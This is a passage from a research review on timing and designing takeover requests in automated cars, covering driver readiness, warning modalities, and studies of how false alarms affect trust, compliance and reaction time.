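The takeover time ends with the driver's first conscious movement, and the buffer is the time left after that to get past the hazard. Drivers with a buffer of five to six seconds had the best results, and longer buffers seemed to add little benefit.

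This finding is weaker than it looks because the researchers compared fast drivers with slow ones rather than giving the same driver different buffers. The budget was always seven seconds, so a buffer of five to six seconds means that the driver took over within one to two. Extra seconds would help if slow drivers did badly because they had less time left, but not if whatever slowed them down also made them drive worse.

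After each takeover, drivers also stated how much more or less time they would have liked. Their answers fit a straight line well:

preferred budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

A driver who took two seconds to respond would have liked about 7.9 seconds in total, and one who took five, about 10.4. Liang and colleagues turned these preferences into an adaptive rule. The car predicts how long the driver will take to respond, then adds 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less and 5.30 seconds if it is more. The rule's average error in matching drivers' stated preferences was 13% smaller than that of a fixed seven seconds.

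The rule is a reasonable start, but nobody has driven with it. The researchers checked it against preferences from the same experiment that produced it. It also has an odd jump in the middle, because a driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds and one with 3.1 gets 8.4. The prediction is the hardest part. In the other Delft paper, the best model was wrong by 0.88 seconds on average, and it used questionnaire answers that drivers gave after the takeover, which is too late for a car to use them in a prediction.

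For a runtime monitor, the larger problem is that the rule calls for more than eight seconds of warning in most cases, while the better simulated monitors gave about four. Liang and colleagues intend the rule mainly for situations that aren't time-critical, and write that in a sudden emergency the car should immediately request a takeover or take evasive action. Their results somewhat support the ten-second limit suggested earlier for motorway speeds, although that limit came from a rough calculation.

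### How much depends on the hazard

In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) timed the later part of each takeover, from the driver's first meaningful movement until the hazard no longer threatened the car. In a simulator, 38 drivers responded either to a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped, or to a crashed car in the left lane. Before the takeover request, they did nothing, held a conversation or performed a spoken memory task.

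With no other task, drivers took about 15.1 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds for the crashed car. They also braked harder and less steadily for the pedestrian. The conversation and the memory task made no significant difference to how long drivers took, so by this measure the hazard mattered far more than the activity.

The result about activities is less secure. Drivers rated takeovers after the memory task as less demanding than takeovers after doing nothing, so the task may not have demanded as much of them as intended. The simulator also recorded the car's movements only once a second, which would hide small differences. The durations are still useful because they start at the driver's first movement, where most takeover times end. A driver could make that movement after three seconds and still need another nine to fifteen seconds to finish. This makes requests hard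 to time, because a designer has to set the timing before anyone knows which hazard a request will be for.

### Drivers who are watching and drivers who are not

Most of these simulator experiments concern Level 3 driving. Level 2 drivers often take over without any signal. In the recordings that Wang and Zhou analysed, drivers who braked or steered started before the automation switched off in 65.6% of cases, typically by less than a tenth of a second. Since there was no takeover request, the recordings can't show how fast drivers react to one.

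Takeovers show that attentive drivers respond to the road and to what they would have done themselves. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to the seconds after each takeover, then used it to estimate how a person would have driven in the seconds before. Drivers were more likely to step in when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than the model predicted a human would.

An attentive driver can also catch what the car has missed. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 of the more dangerous takeovers and found 323 in which the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those, the vehicle was visible on video but was missing from the car's recorded data, or appeared there late or inconsistently. The recordings don't show whether a sensor or some other part was responsible. Even so, this is a strong reason to keep Level 2 drivers engaged, because faults in the car's software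 don't affect what the driver can see.

The two kinds of driver therefore need different warnings. A Level 2 driver probably has some idea of the scene already, so a short signal to look back at the road may be enough. A Level 3 driver may not have looked at the road for ten minutes, and needs a clear request to take over, more time, and help working out what is happening.

### Sound, vibration or a display

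A driver who is looking at a phone can easily miss a light on the dashboard. In *Buzz Buzz* (2021), a doctoral thesis on vibration cues, Shivam Pandey reviews experiments that compared warning signals. In one, sound, vibration and a display together worked best overall, and a display alone worked worst. In another, urgent signals that combined several senses brought drivers back to manual control faster, and display-only warnings led to poorer takeovers. Using more senses made warnings more annoying to people, but it increased their perceived urgency more.

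A takeover request should therefore use at least sound or vibration, with a display to add detail once the driver looks. A notice that only reports poor visibility should not use the same combination, because it would feel urgent when it isn't and make real takeover requests harder to recognise.

Vibration can also carry information. Pandey had people play the game Fruit Ninja while a simulated Level 4 car drove, and some of them wore a device that vibrated differently for different road and traffic situations. Those who got the vibrations correctly answered more questions about the traffic and looked up less often. They played the game about as well as the others and did not find the vibrations disruptive.

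Such cues could help keep a Level 3 driver informed, but looking up less is good only if the cues are reliable. A driver who has come to depend on them would be less likely to spot a hazard that the monitor had missed. The experiment tested awareness, not takeovers, so it doesn't show whether the cues would save time when the car asked the driver to take over.

### Advance notice and urgent requests

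When the car can predict that it will have to stop driving, it can warn the driver in two stages, with an early notice to get ready and a later request to act. Liang and colleagues describe the early notice as a comfort buffer, because the driver doesn't have to act on it immediately.

More notice isn't always better. In one study of two-stage warnings, drivers were most satisfied when the stages were seven seconds apart. With nine seconds, they gave more of their attention to what they had been doing before. In another study, drivers chose among margins of three to six seconds. Four was the most popular, although every driver took over successfully at every margin. A very early request may also feel like a false alarm, because the driver looks up and sees nothing wrong.

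A two-stage warning suits roadworks on the map or the end of a permitted motorway section. A monitor that warns four seconds before a collision does not leave time for two stages. If its score rose slowly, as it might in thickening fog, the monitor could still give a useful early warning. This would only prompt the driver to look at the road, and a stronger signal would follow if the score kept rising.

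### Explaining a warning when the monitor knows only that something is unusual

In the Delft experiments by Azimi and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues, drivers who looked up could see why the car had alerted them, because there was a crash, a pedestrian or roadworks ahead. After a SelfOracle warning, a driver might look up and see nothing wrong, and would then probably take longer to take over than the published times.

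Other monitors could offer more help. A rule-checker can identify the rule and the vehicle involved, such as an oncoming car that is too close for an overtake. A monitor that reads the driving software's own messages might be able to point to an object that keeps appearing and disappearing. An unfamiliarity score alone supports only a general warning, such as "Unusual conditions. Watch the road." The car could add "heavy rain" if a rain sensor confirms it, but the warning shouldn't include a guessed reason, because a wrong one would make the driver look in the wrong place.

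Drivers also need time to use an explanation. The closest evidence is *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people respond to a car's suggestions when they know how accurate the car is. The researchers first asked 315 people to rate the gains and losses from different outcomes, such as avoiding a collision or swerving unnecessarily. From these ratings they calculated the best choice at each level of accuracy. Two groups of 54 people then made such choices in a simulator.

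The calculation weights each outcome by its probability. If p is the chance that the car is right, then

value of a choice = p × (its value if the car is right) + (1 − p) × (its value if the car is wrong)

Suppose a driver rates avoiding a real hazard at +10, hitting it at −10, swerving unnecessarily at −2 and carrying on safely at 0 (these ratings are invented). If 28% of warnings are correct, swerving is worth about +1.4 and carrying on −2.8, so the driver should swerve. If only 2.7% are correct, swerving is worth about −1.7 and carrying on −0.3, so a driver who knows how often the monitor is right has a good reason to ignore it.

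When people had more than 3.5 seconds, their choices came close to the calculated best. With less time, they tended to make a simple, cautious choice, such as avoiding the collision, whatever the car suggested. "Best" here means consistent with people's own ratings, which isn't quite the same as safe. But the result suggests that displaying the system's uncertainty is of little use in an emergency, because drivers won't have time to consider it.

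Zhang and colleagues also tried voice alerts that became more urgent as a driver's choices moved away from the best one. The alerts seemed to help, but with only eight participants, and only four in a follow-up that added visual cues, the results justify little more than a proper trial.

On this evidence, an urgent request should contain an instruction and, at most, a direction to look in. Percentages and reasons belong in early notices or on a screen the driver can read once the car has slowed down. Azimi and colleagues used a spoken request for the driver to take control until the car could resume, and it included no reason.

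### Checking that the driver is ready

Regulators require Level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver can take over. Azimi and colleagues review the kinds of evidence available.

| Evidence | What it can indicate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Camera on the face and eyes | Whether the driver is awake and looking at the road | Looking isn't the same as understanding |
| Steering and pedal movements | How well the driver is controlling the car | Most useful only after the handover |
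| Heart rate and skin conductance | Stress, effort or tiredness | The signals are hard to interpret |
| Brain activity | Attention and mental load | The driver has to wear sensors on the head |

Their own experiment shows how tricky skin and brain measurements are. During the conversation and the memory task, drivers' skin produced *fewer* of the brief responses that researchers often take as a sign of arousal. An incorrect recording procedure made the brain data from nine of the 38 participants unusable, even though the experiment took place in a laboratory with specialists present.

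Cameras are more practical and can record how often a driver glances at the road. In the Delft experiment, the number of glances was the best predictor of how quickly a driver's eyes returned to the road. On the Austrian test track, people reading colour words from a phone glanced up about every four seconds at 30 km/h and every three at 50 km/h. A car could count these glances and start slowing earlier for a driver who hasn't looked up for a minute.

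Sun and colleagues, however, describe eyes on the road and hands on the wheel as weak indicators of a safe takeover. A further test, such as asking the driver to press a button, would show that they are awake and responding, but a two-second check would use half of a four-second warning.

The car can instead check the driver by watching how they drive in the first seconds after the handover. Sun and colleagues built a system for this, which works as follows:

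1. It simulates a driver with human limits. This driver misjudges distances, reacts strongly to things that approach fast, and acts after a delay of up to two seconds.
2. It runs many versions of this simulated driver, each with different limits, and compares them with what the real driver has just done.
3. It gives more weight to the versions that match best, and it keeps updating them as the driver's behaviour changes.
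4. It runs the matching versions forward to predict whether the driver is about to do something dangerous.

In a simulator study with 41 people, the researchers report that the adaptive system caught more hazardous takeovers, and caught them earlier, than versions that didn't adapt. The participants were 23 years old on average and all met the same kind of motorway roadworks, so the study doesn't show how well the system works for older drivers or other hazards. Such a system would also raise false alarms. If it corrects a driver who was steering sensibly round something the car hadn't detected, the correction could cause a crash.

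### What the car has to keep doing

While the driver responds, the car must continue to steer and keep its distance from other vehicles. It must also leave enough time and road for a minimal risk manoeuvre, so it can't wait until the end of the driver's time budget to decide to stop.

The car should hand over braking and steering separately. In the simulator that Sun and colleagues used, pressing the brake pedal also switched off the automatic steering. A real driver might brake while still holding a phone in both hands, which would leave nobody steering. It would be safer if the car let the driver brake at once but kept steering within its lane until it detected a firm and sensible movement of the wheel. The driver would still need to be able to swerve in an emergency, so the threshold for handing over the steering can't be too high.

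Collision protection should continue after the driver has full control. If it ended as soon as the driver touched the wheel, the hazard would often still be ahead. Wang and Zhou recommend assessing the danger throughout the driver's response, based on the gap, the vehicle ahead and how hard the driver is braking. If the braking won't be enough, the car can add to it, as some brake assistance systems already do.

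## Why people stop responding to alarms that are often false

Even a well-timed takeover request fails if the driver has learned to ignore it. Researchers studied this problem in aviation, factories and hospitals long before cars could drive themselves. They call it the cry-wolf effect, after the fable in which villagers ignore a boy's warning about a real wolf because his earlier warnings were false. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz used the phrase in the title of his 1984 book, *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms*.

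In this account, false alarms reduce people's trust in an alarm, and people who trust it less respond more slowly and less often. Ignoring a false alarm does no harm in itself, but people may start to treat true alarms the same way. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) traces the many false alarms in safety-related work to a "fail-safe" approach, in which designers set thresholds very low so that the system misses as few critical events as possible. People may then miss the events that the system detects, because they have stopped responding to its alarms.

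### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, an engineering researcher at Tel Aviv University, distinguished two ways people use an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means not acting or checking while it is silent. A cook who runs to the kitchen when the smoke alarm sounds but also checks the oven every five minutes complies with the alarm without relying on it.

People's compliance with an alarm (acting when it sounds) should depend on its precision, the share of its warnings that are correct, while their reliance on it (assuming all is well when it is silent) should depend on the share of silences that are correct. False alarms should therefore lower compliance without affecting reliance, and misses should do the opposite. If an alarm never misses a problem but half of its warnings are false, it makes sense to check each warning before acting on it, but there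 is no reason to look for problems while the alarm is silent.

People who comply less with alarms respond late to real hazards, while people who rely less on them keep looking away from their other tasks. These interruptions are a nuisance for a pilot but could make a Level 3 driver safer.

### Pilots with an unreliable alarm

Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens tested this theory in an experiment published in 2006. Pilots flew a simulated drone and searched for targets on the ground while an alarm helped them watch four gauges for system failures. More misses by the alarm affected only reliance, but more false alarms seemed to affect both reliance and compliance. The false-alarm result was statistically weak, partly because each pilot met only two or three errors of the kind their alarm mainly made.

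Wickens, Dixon and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005) and tracked the pilots' eyes. Each of the 39 student pilots faced ten system failures. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the fourth group's gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The researchers described both imperfect alarms as 60% reliable.

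When pilots had little else to do, every group detected every failure. The groups differed when a failure happened while the pilot was inspecting a target.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected while busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Average response time while busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Share of looking time spent on the gauges in quiet periods | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |

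After an alarm, busy pilots in the false-alarm group took 16 seconds to look at the gauges, compared with about four seconds for pilots whose alarm was perfect or mostly missed failures. The false-alarm group then spent about seven seconds longer than the perfect-alarm group checking that the failure was real. Pilots whose alarm missed failures still responded quickly when it sounded, but they watched the gauges more while it was silent and seemed to find fewer targets on the ground.

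Most of this fits Meyer's theory, except that during quiet periods pilots in the false-alarm group looked at the gauges about twice as much as pilots in the perfect-alarm group, even though their alarm rarely missed a failure.

Three false alarms seem too few to cause such a large drop in performance. The researchers told the pilots in advance which kind of error to expect, so the instructions may have caused some of the distrust. The detection rates are also based on only ten failures per pilot.

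### False alarms that damage both responses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley designed a stronger test, reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006) and published in a journal the following year. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They pressed a key if the gauge's value left the permitted range. Each student completed 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a failure.

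The two unreliable alarms were both right in 60% of trials, and their errors mirrored each other.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False-alarm group | Miss group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | – | 40 of 40 | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 |
| Correct silences | – | 40 of 40 | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 |
| Response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time when the alarm correctly sounded | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

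Students whose alarm missed some failures responded to it as fast as students with a perfect alarm, so the misses hadn't harmed their compliance. Students whose alarm gave false alarms took about four times as long. They were also slower than students who had no alarm and had to find every failure themselves, so they would have done better to ignore theirs.

To measure reliance, Dixon and colleagues looked at how well students controlled the joystick at the start of each trial, before any failure or alarm. The average tracking error was 243 in the false-alarm group, 182 in the miss group, and 98 and 131 in the other two groups. The false-alarm group's alarm never missed a failure, so these students had no reason to look at the gauge until it sounded, but their poor tracking suggests that they kept checking it. The difference between 243 and 182 could be chance, so it is safer to conclude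 that false alarms harmed tracking at least as much as misses did.

One likely reason is that people notice false alarms, which are loud and obviously wrong, more easily than misses. They may then decide that the whole system is unreliable, without asking which kind of error it makes. The alarms may also have distracted people, since the false-alarm group heard 72 and the miss group only eight. Dixon and colleagues also considered whether students were checking the gauge early to respond faster when an alarm came, but these students responded more slowly.

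Some other experiments have found that misses also lower compliance slightly. Meyer's distinction still helps describe what people do, but a designer can't assume that false alarms affect only one of the two responses.

### Responding to about the share of alarms believed true

Many people respond to roughly the proportion of alarms they believe to be true and ignore the rest. Psychologists call this probability matching, and Bliss, Gilson and Deaton studied it in 1995 with alarms of varying reliability.

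In an invented example, an alarm sounds 100 times and 30 of the alarms are true. The person can't tell which ones.

| Strategy | True alarms acted on | False alarms acted on | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to every alarm | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Ignore every alarm | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Respond to a random 30% | 9 | 21 | 58 |

If q is the share of alarms that are true, someone who matches it makes the correct decision in a share

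q² + (1 − q)²

of cases, which is 0.58 here. Ignoring every alarm would give more correct decisions, and responding to every alarm would catch all 30 hazards instead of nine. Matching is never the best strategy unless the two extremes are equally good. All the alarms look the same to this person, so if one is worth acting on, given the costs of a missed hazard and a needless response, they all are.

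Matching works much worse when precision is low, as it is likely to be for rare failures. If a monitor's warnings are correct 2.7% of the time, as in one of the earlier worked examples, a driver who matched would act on about one warning in 37 and would be no more likely to act on a true warning than on a false one.

The calculation changes if people can check whether an alarm is true. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students in the false-alarm group responded to 93% of true alarms and 35% of false ones, or about 48 of the 72 alarms. That is 67%, fairly close to the 56% that were true, but the students clearly weren't choosing at random. A response rate close to the share of alarms that are true doesn't prove that people are guessing, so researchers have to count responses to true and false alarms separately.

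### When an unreliable aid is worse than none

Wickens and Dixon (2007) compared results from earlier experiments and estimated that people do worse with an automated aid than without one when its reliability is below about 70%. Reliability here means the share of the aid's outputs that are correct, counting silence as an output. Wickens later put the threshold at around 75%.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis more rigorously for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Using 12 studies, they found a similar crossover of 65%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, too wide for the figure to serve as a design limit. When half of all trials contain a failure, a coin toss is 50% reliable, so the lower end of the interval would include aids that do worse than a coin toss.

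A bigger problem for runtime monitors is that reliability counts correct silences as well as correct warnings. If one in 10,000 three-second windows contained a misbehaviour, SelfOracle's stricter setting would be right in about 99.8% of windows, almost always by staying silent. That is far above any proposed crossover, even though about 97% of its warnings would be false. If correct silences were excluded, its reliability would be under 3%.

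Rein and colleagues had the same problem with Conflict Probe, a tool that predicts up to 20 minutes ahead whether aircraft will come too close. It scored above the 65% line when they counted every correct silence and below it when they counted none. Precision would be more useful to the person who hears the alarms, but they couldn't find a cutoff for it. In the 12 studies, precision had no statistically reliable relationship with how much the aid helped.

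Wickens and Dixon also based the estimate only on studies in which people could see the underlying data for themselves and knew that the aid could be wrong. A driver who gets a warning based on an unfamiliarity score can look at the road but can't see what raised the score.

The alarms in the drone and joystick experiments were 60% reliable, which is below most estimates of the crossover, so they could be expected to do more harm than good. False alarms might do less damage to people's responses when the alarm is more reliable overall.

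### Trust, self-confidence and feedback

If the cry-wolf effect works through trust, people who trust an alarm more should use it more. One theory adds that people follow an aid if they trust it more than they trust themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer tested this with 80 students, who had to decide from the length of bars on a screen whether a product was faulty. Half of the products were faulty. Each student worked alone first, then with an aid that recommended "sort out" or "pass". The aid was right 90% of the time for some students and 70% for others. During the main test, half of the students found out after each decision whether they had been right.

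The study reports a sensitivity score, which measures how well someone separates faulty products from good ones. The percentages below are converted from those scores. The conversion assumes that people made both kinds of error equally often.

| | Decisions that were correct |
|---|---|
| Students working alone | 81% |
| Better aid by itself | 90% |
| Students with the better aid, no feedback | 84% |
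| Students with the better aid and feedback | 89% |
| Worse aid by itself | 70% |
| Students with the worse aid, with or without feedback | 79% |

Students without feedback did not use the better aid enough. They scored 84%, which wasn't significantly better than working alone, and they could have reached 90% by always following its recommendations. They should have ignored the worse aid, but they followed it often enough to do worse than they had alone.

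Students' trust in the aid only weakly predicted how much they used it, and their self-confidence didn't predict it. Trust had a correlation of 0.31 with reliance, accounting for about a tenth of the differences between students, and no significant correlation with compliance. Feedback raised both compliance and reliance without changing how much trust students reported. Asking people whether they trust an alarm is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how they respond when it sounds.

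Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that students treated the aid as a teammate, feeling they should listen to it even when it was bad and contribute something themselves even when it was better than they were. The guess is plausible, but the researchers made it after seeing the results and did not test it.

Feedback helped in this experiment because it was immediate and clear, but a driver may not get any. If a warning sounds, the car slows down and nothing else happens, the driver can't easily tell whether the warning was false or the car avoided a real hazard.

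### Evidence against a simple cry-wolf effect

The clearest counter-evidence comes from air traffic control. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used radar records to study 495 real-world alerts about aircraft that might come too close to each other. Forty-five percent were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. If false alerts taught controllers to ignore the system, centres with more of them should have had more missed or delayed responses to true alerts.

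Air traffic controllers at centres with higher false-alert rates left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that these included true ones, and responses were no slower. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. The researchers concluded that the alerts did not need major changes. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), their conference paper on almost the same set of alerts, reports that the records came from five facilities and that a higher false-alert rate was not associated with more cases of aircraft coming too close to each other.

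The alarm in the joystick experiment had nearly the same share of false alarms, 44%. Students in that experiment took four times as long to respond as students with a perfect alarm, but controllers showed no delay, so the share of false alarms can't be the whole explanation.

The controller study is also limited because it compared only five facilities, which may have differed in ways that hid an effect. The highest false-alert rate at any of them was 58%, so the results provide little evidence about how people respond to an alarm that is false 97% of the time.

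More false alarms can sometimes improve performance. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots control a cursor while watching for aircraft on a collision course. In the first experiment, the alert made ten false alarms and ten misses in 80 events. In the second, with different pilots, it made 16 false alarms and four misses. The second group detected conflicts much more accurately and controlled the cursor better, but responded about a second slower in some conditions, a mild cry-wolf effect.

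Wickens and Colcombe couldn't fully explain such a large improvement. They warned against applying the result to alarms with much lower precision, since about 70% of the alerts in their second experiment were true. In related work for a doctoral dissertation, Colcombe found the opposite for the second task, where higher false-alarm rates made people worse at tracking and at remembering information. Song and Wolfe note in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) that the evidence from driving is also mixed.

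### Why controllers kept responding

No experiment has compared controllers and students directly, so the reasons for the difference are partly guesswork. Expertise is one plausible reason. Controllers watch the traffic as their main job and often act before an alert, so they don't depend on alerts to notice a conflict. The students were new to their task, and their gauge was hard to read.

Controllers also have time to check an alert. Their system predicts conflicts about two to three minutes ahead, whereas the better simulated monitors for self-driving cars gave about four seconds of warning. The drone experiment suggests that time and attention matter a great deal, because pilots with an unreliable alarm missed failures only when they were busy. The radar records hint at the same thing, since controllers complied less with alerts about conflicts that were difficult to picture, which would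 also have been harder to check.

People are probably more likely to keep responding to alarms if they understand why some are false. The conflict alert uses each aircraft's current speed and heading, so a controller who knows that one aircraft is about to turn could see at once why the alert sounded and why it didn't matter. That false alarm need not make the controller doubt the next one. A driver who looks up after an unfamiliarity warning and sees an ordinary road learns that the monitor was wrong, but not why.

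*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of 315 conflict alerts in West African airspace over 11 months, warns that controllers who come to distrust conflict alerts because they are often false might also disregard other alarms that have the same sound. This is one more reason for a car to use different signals for visibility notices and takeover requests.

The consequences of ignoring an alarm may also matter, but research on advice is mixed. Wiczorek and Meyer cite one study in which people took more advice when the stakes were higher, and another in which people did more of a task themselves as the risk rose. Controllers and drivers both know that ignoring a true alert could lead to a collision, but experience may teach drivers that ignoring warnings is safe. If 97% of a monitor's warnings are false, a driver who ignores them all will do so without harm more than 30 times,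 on average, before one is true.

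## What driving experiments found about trust, reaction time and use

A driver can check many warnings by looking through the windscreen, which is easier than reading the gauges in the drone and joystick experiments. That might protect drivers from the cry-wolf effect, or it might show them sooner that an alarm was wrong. Researchers have looked for the effect in drivers' trust ratings, their reaction times, and whether they act on the warnings. False warnings barely changed trust ratings in two experiments with automated cars, but random false alarms reduced trust in an experiment with manual driving. The effects on what drivers did varied between studies.

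### Trust ratings

*Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment closest to Level 3 driving. Fifty-nine people played Tetris on a touchscreen while a simulated car drove itself. One group got eight takeover requests, all for real hazards such as a deer or a construction zone ahead. A second group also got eight requests, but four were false. A third group met eight hazards but got requests for only four of them. Every 25 seconds, the drivers rated their trust in the car on a scale from 0 to 10.

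Average trust was 7.97 when every request was correct, 7.70 when half were false, and 5.60 when the car missed half of the hazards. The difference between the first two could easily be chance. In the joystick experiment, false alarms did at least as much damage as misses, but here a false request interrupted a game of Tetris, while a missed one left the player looking at the game as the car headed for a stationary bus.

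The result is only partly reassuring about false requests. The researchers had told these drivers that the car might give false alarms, which may have reduced their disappointment. Drivers who suspected a false alarm still had to take the wheel, because the automation switched itself off when the request sounded. The comparison also covers only what drivers said, not how quickly or how well they took over.

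*A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2019) examined whether the timing of a false alarm matters. Nineteen students each sat through 16 three-minute drives in a moving simulator, with four hazards per drive. They pressed buttons on the steering wheel to raise or lower their trust rating between 1 and 5.

| Alarms during the drive | Average trust |
|---|---|
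| One for each hazard | 3.51 |
| One for each hazard, plus a false alarm before the last hazard | 3.44 |
| One for each hazard, plus a false alarm at the start | 3.29 |
| None | 3.18 |

The researchers found no reliable difference between an early false alarm and a late one, although the early one looks worse. The only clear result was that trust was lower in drives without any alarms than in drives with all four correct alarms, whether or not those drives also had the late false alarm.

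Trust fell within ten seconds of 25.2% of the false alarms and rose within ten seconds of 18.5%. The falls are hard to interpret, because trust also fell soon after a correct alarm in about half of the drives that had correct alarms. Each of those drives had four correct alarms and at most one false one, so trust had more chances to fall after a correct alarm. People adjusted their ratings constantly, and a false alarm was only one of the possible reasons.

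A car might be able to detect falling trust without asking the driver. Ayoub and colleagues trained a program to tell trust from distrust using heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements. It was right 81.6% of the time, but always guessing "trust" would have been right 78% of the time, because drivers reported trust in 1,745 of the 2,229 ratings. With equal numbers of trust and distrust ratings, the program's accuracy was 74.8%, clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers left out the drivers who got false requests, since their trust hadn't fallen, so the program has not been shown to recognise distrust caused by false alarms.

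In Wiczorek and Meyer's product-sorting experiment, how much people said they trusted an aid only weakly predicted how much they used it, so a driver who reports a trust of 7.7 could still hesitate at the next request.

### Reaction time

Bliss and Acton (2003), in *Alarm mistrust in automobiles*, had 70 people drive a simulator with collision alarms that were right 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. The alarms came from the dashboard in one experiment and from different directions in another. In both, drivers reacted and swerved significantly better when the alarms were more reliable, but they still failed to avoid collisions after reliable alarms.

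*Effects of Single versus Multiple Warnings on Driver Performance* (Cummings, Kilgore and colleagues, 2007) found in a study of 40 drivers that the harm can depend on the hazard. Each driver made two simulated drives with 32 warnings each, of which eight were false in one drive and 24 in the other. The warnings concerned a hazard ahead, a gust of wind that pushed the car out of its lane, or a vehicle coming up fast from behind. To keep the drivers distracted, a screen in the car regularly gave them small sums to do.

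When most of the warnings were false, drivers responded to hazards ahead and to lane drift as quickly as before. They were slower only when a vehicle approached from behind. Drivers can check most warnings about what is in front by glancing at the road, but for a warning about the rear they have to check the mirror and guess what the other driver will do. Cummings and colleagues think the unreliable alarm made people put off this harder decision even longer.

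The share of correct responses fell from 86% to 58% when most warnings were false. (The paper's text gives these figures for vehicles from behind, but its table gives them for all events, which fits the overall figure of 72%.) Drivers did worse with both true and false warnings. They correctly did nothing after 98.3% of false warnings when these were rare, but after only 60.7% when they were common. That averages about nine needless swerves or bouts of hard braking per drive when false warnings were common, compared with one every seven drives when they were rare.

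Drivers didn't notice how often this happened. Depending on the type of warning, 82% to 92% said they could tell when it was false, but their success rates were between 49% and 66%. With the unreliable alarm, they also sped for 3.4% of the distance instead of 8.5%. The researchers read this as caution, though the needless braking would also have kept speeds down.

Cummings and colleagues conclude that drivers may be better off without warnings if many are false. This may be right, but their experiment can't show it because nobody in it drove without warnings.

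*Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a single false alert had a large effect. Eighty people drove on a simulated motorway at 120 km/h with cruise control. Three times in about half an hour, they received an alert, by voice or on the instrument display, to make way for an emergency vehicle. When the alert was true, an ambulance or police car doing 165 km/h arrived about 18 seconds later, so it was roughly 225 metres behind when the alert began. The first alert was false for half of the drivers, and the second was false for the others.

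The researchers measured how many seconds the emergency vehicle lost because the driver was in its way.

| | False alert came first | False alert came second |
|---|---|---|
| Delay at the first true alert | 8.45 s | 1.58 s |
| Delay at the second true alert | 3.95 s | 3.60 s |

Drivers whose only experience of the system was a false alert held up the emergency vehicle for almost seven seconds longer. By the last alert, every driver had received one true and one false alert, and the order no longer made a significant difference. Weibull and colleagues therefore suspect that the proportion of false alerts matters more than their order. Since every driver got a false alert, the experiment can't show whether false alerts lengthened the delays of nearly four seconds at the end. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, published in 2024, drivers who got only true alerts moved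 over better than drivers who also got false ones.

A driver's delay can also include time spent checking the alert, on top of reaction time. These drivers had 18 seconds, so someone who waited to see flashing lights in the mirror before moving over had noticed the alert and was checking it. The same habit would be much more dangerous in an emergency with four seconds of warning.

### Whether drivers act on the warnings

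Drivers seem to forgive unnecessary alarms, which concern something real, far more readily than false ones. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested this with 64 people who drove manually through a simulated town with a 35 mph limit. Everyone met the same 17 events, of which five would have ended in a collision if the driver had done nothing and 12 were harmless, such as a vehicle parking.

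There were four groups of 16. One got no warnings, and one got warnings only for the five dangerous events. The other two got those five warnings plus 12 unneeded ones, which came at the harmless events for one group and at random for the other.

Lees and Lee counted both systems as 29% accurate, almost the same as SelfOracle's 28% precision in simulated bad weather. Despite their equal accuracy, the systems affected drivers differently: random false alarms reduced trust and compliance, while unnecessary alarms encouraged drivers to trust and comply with later warnings.

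Their explanation is that a driver who gets an unnecessary warning about a parking vehicle can see what set it off and learns what the system reacts to, while a random alarm teaches only that the system can be wrong. Precision figures also depend heavily on who decides which warnings are correct. An engineer who accepts any warning about something real would put precision at 100% for the system with unnecessary alarms and 29% for the system with random alarms.

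An experiment on warnings sent between cars supports the same conclusion. Naujoks, Kiesel and Neukum (2016) had 80 people drive in a simulated city, some with a reliable system and some with an unreliable one. According to *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* (Bauder, Paula and colleagues, 2024), false warnings made the system less effective and less acceptable, but drivers were more accepting of a needless warning if they could understand the reason for it.

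Other studies found that false alarms made little difference. Maltz and Shinar (2004) tested imperfect collision warnings, and Song and Wolfe report that drivers complied similarly at different false-alarm rates. Lees and Lee, however, cite the same experiment among those linking high false-alarm rates with abrupt, unwarranted reactions and more driving errors. The two summaries may be compatible, because drivers who comply at the same rate when more warnings are false will also react needlessly more often.

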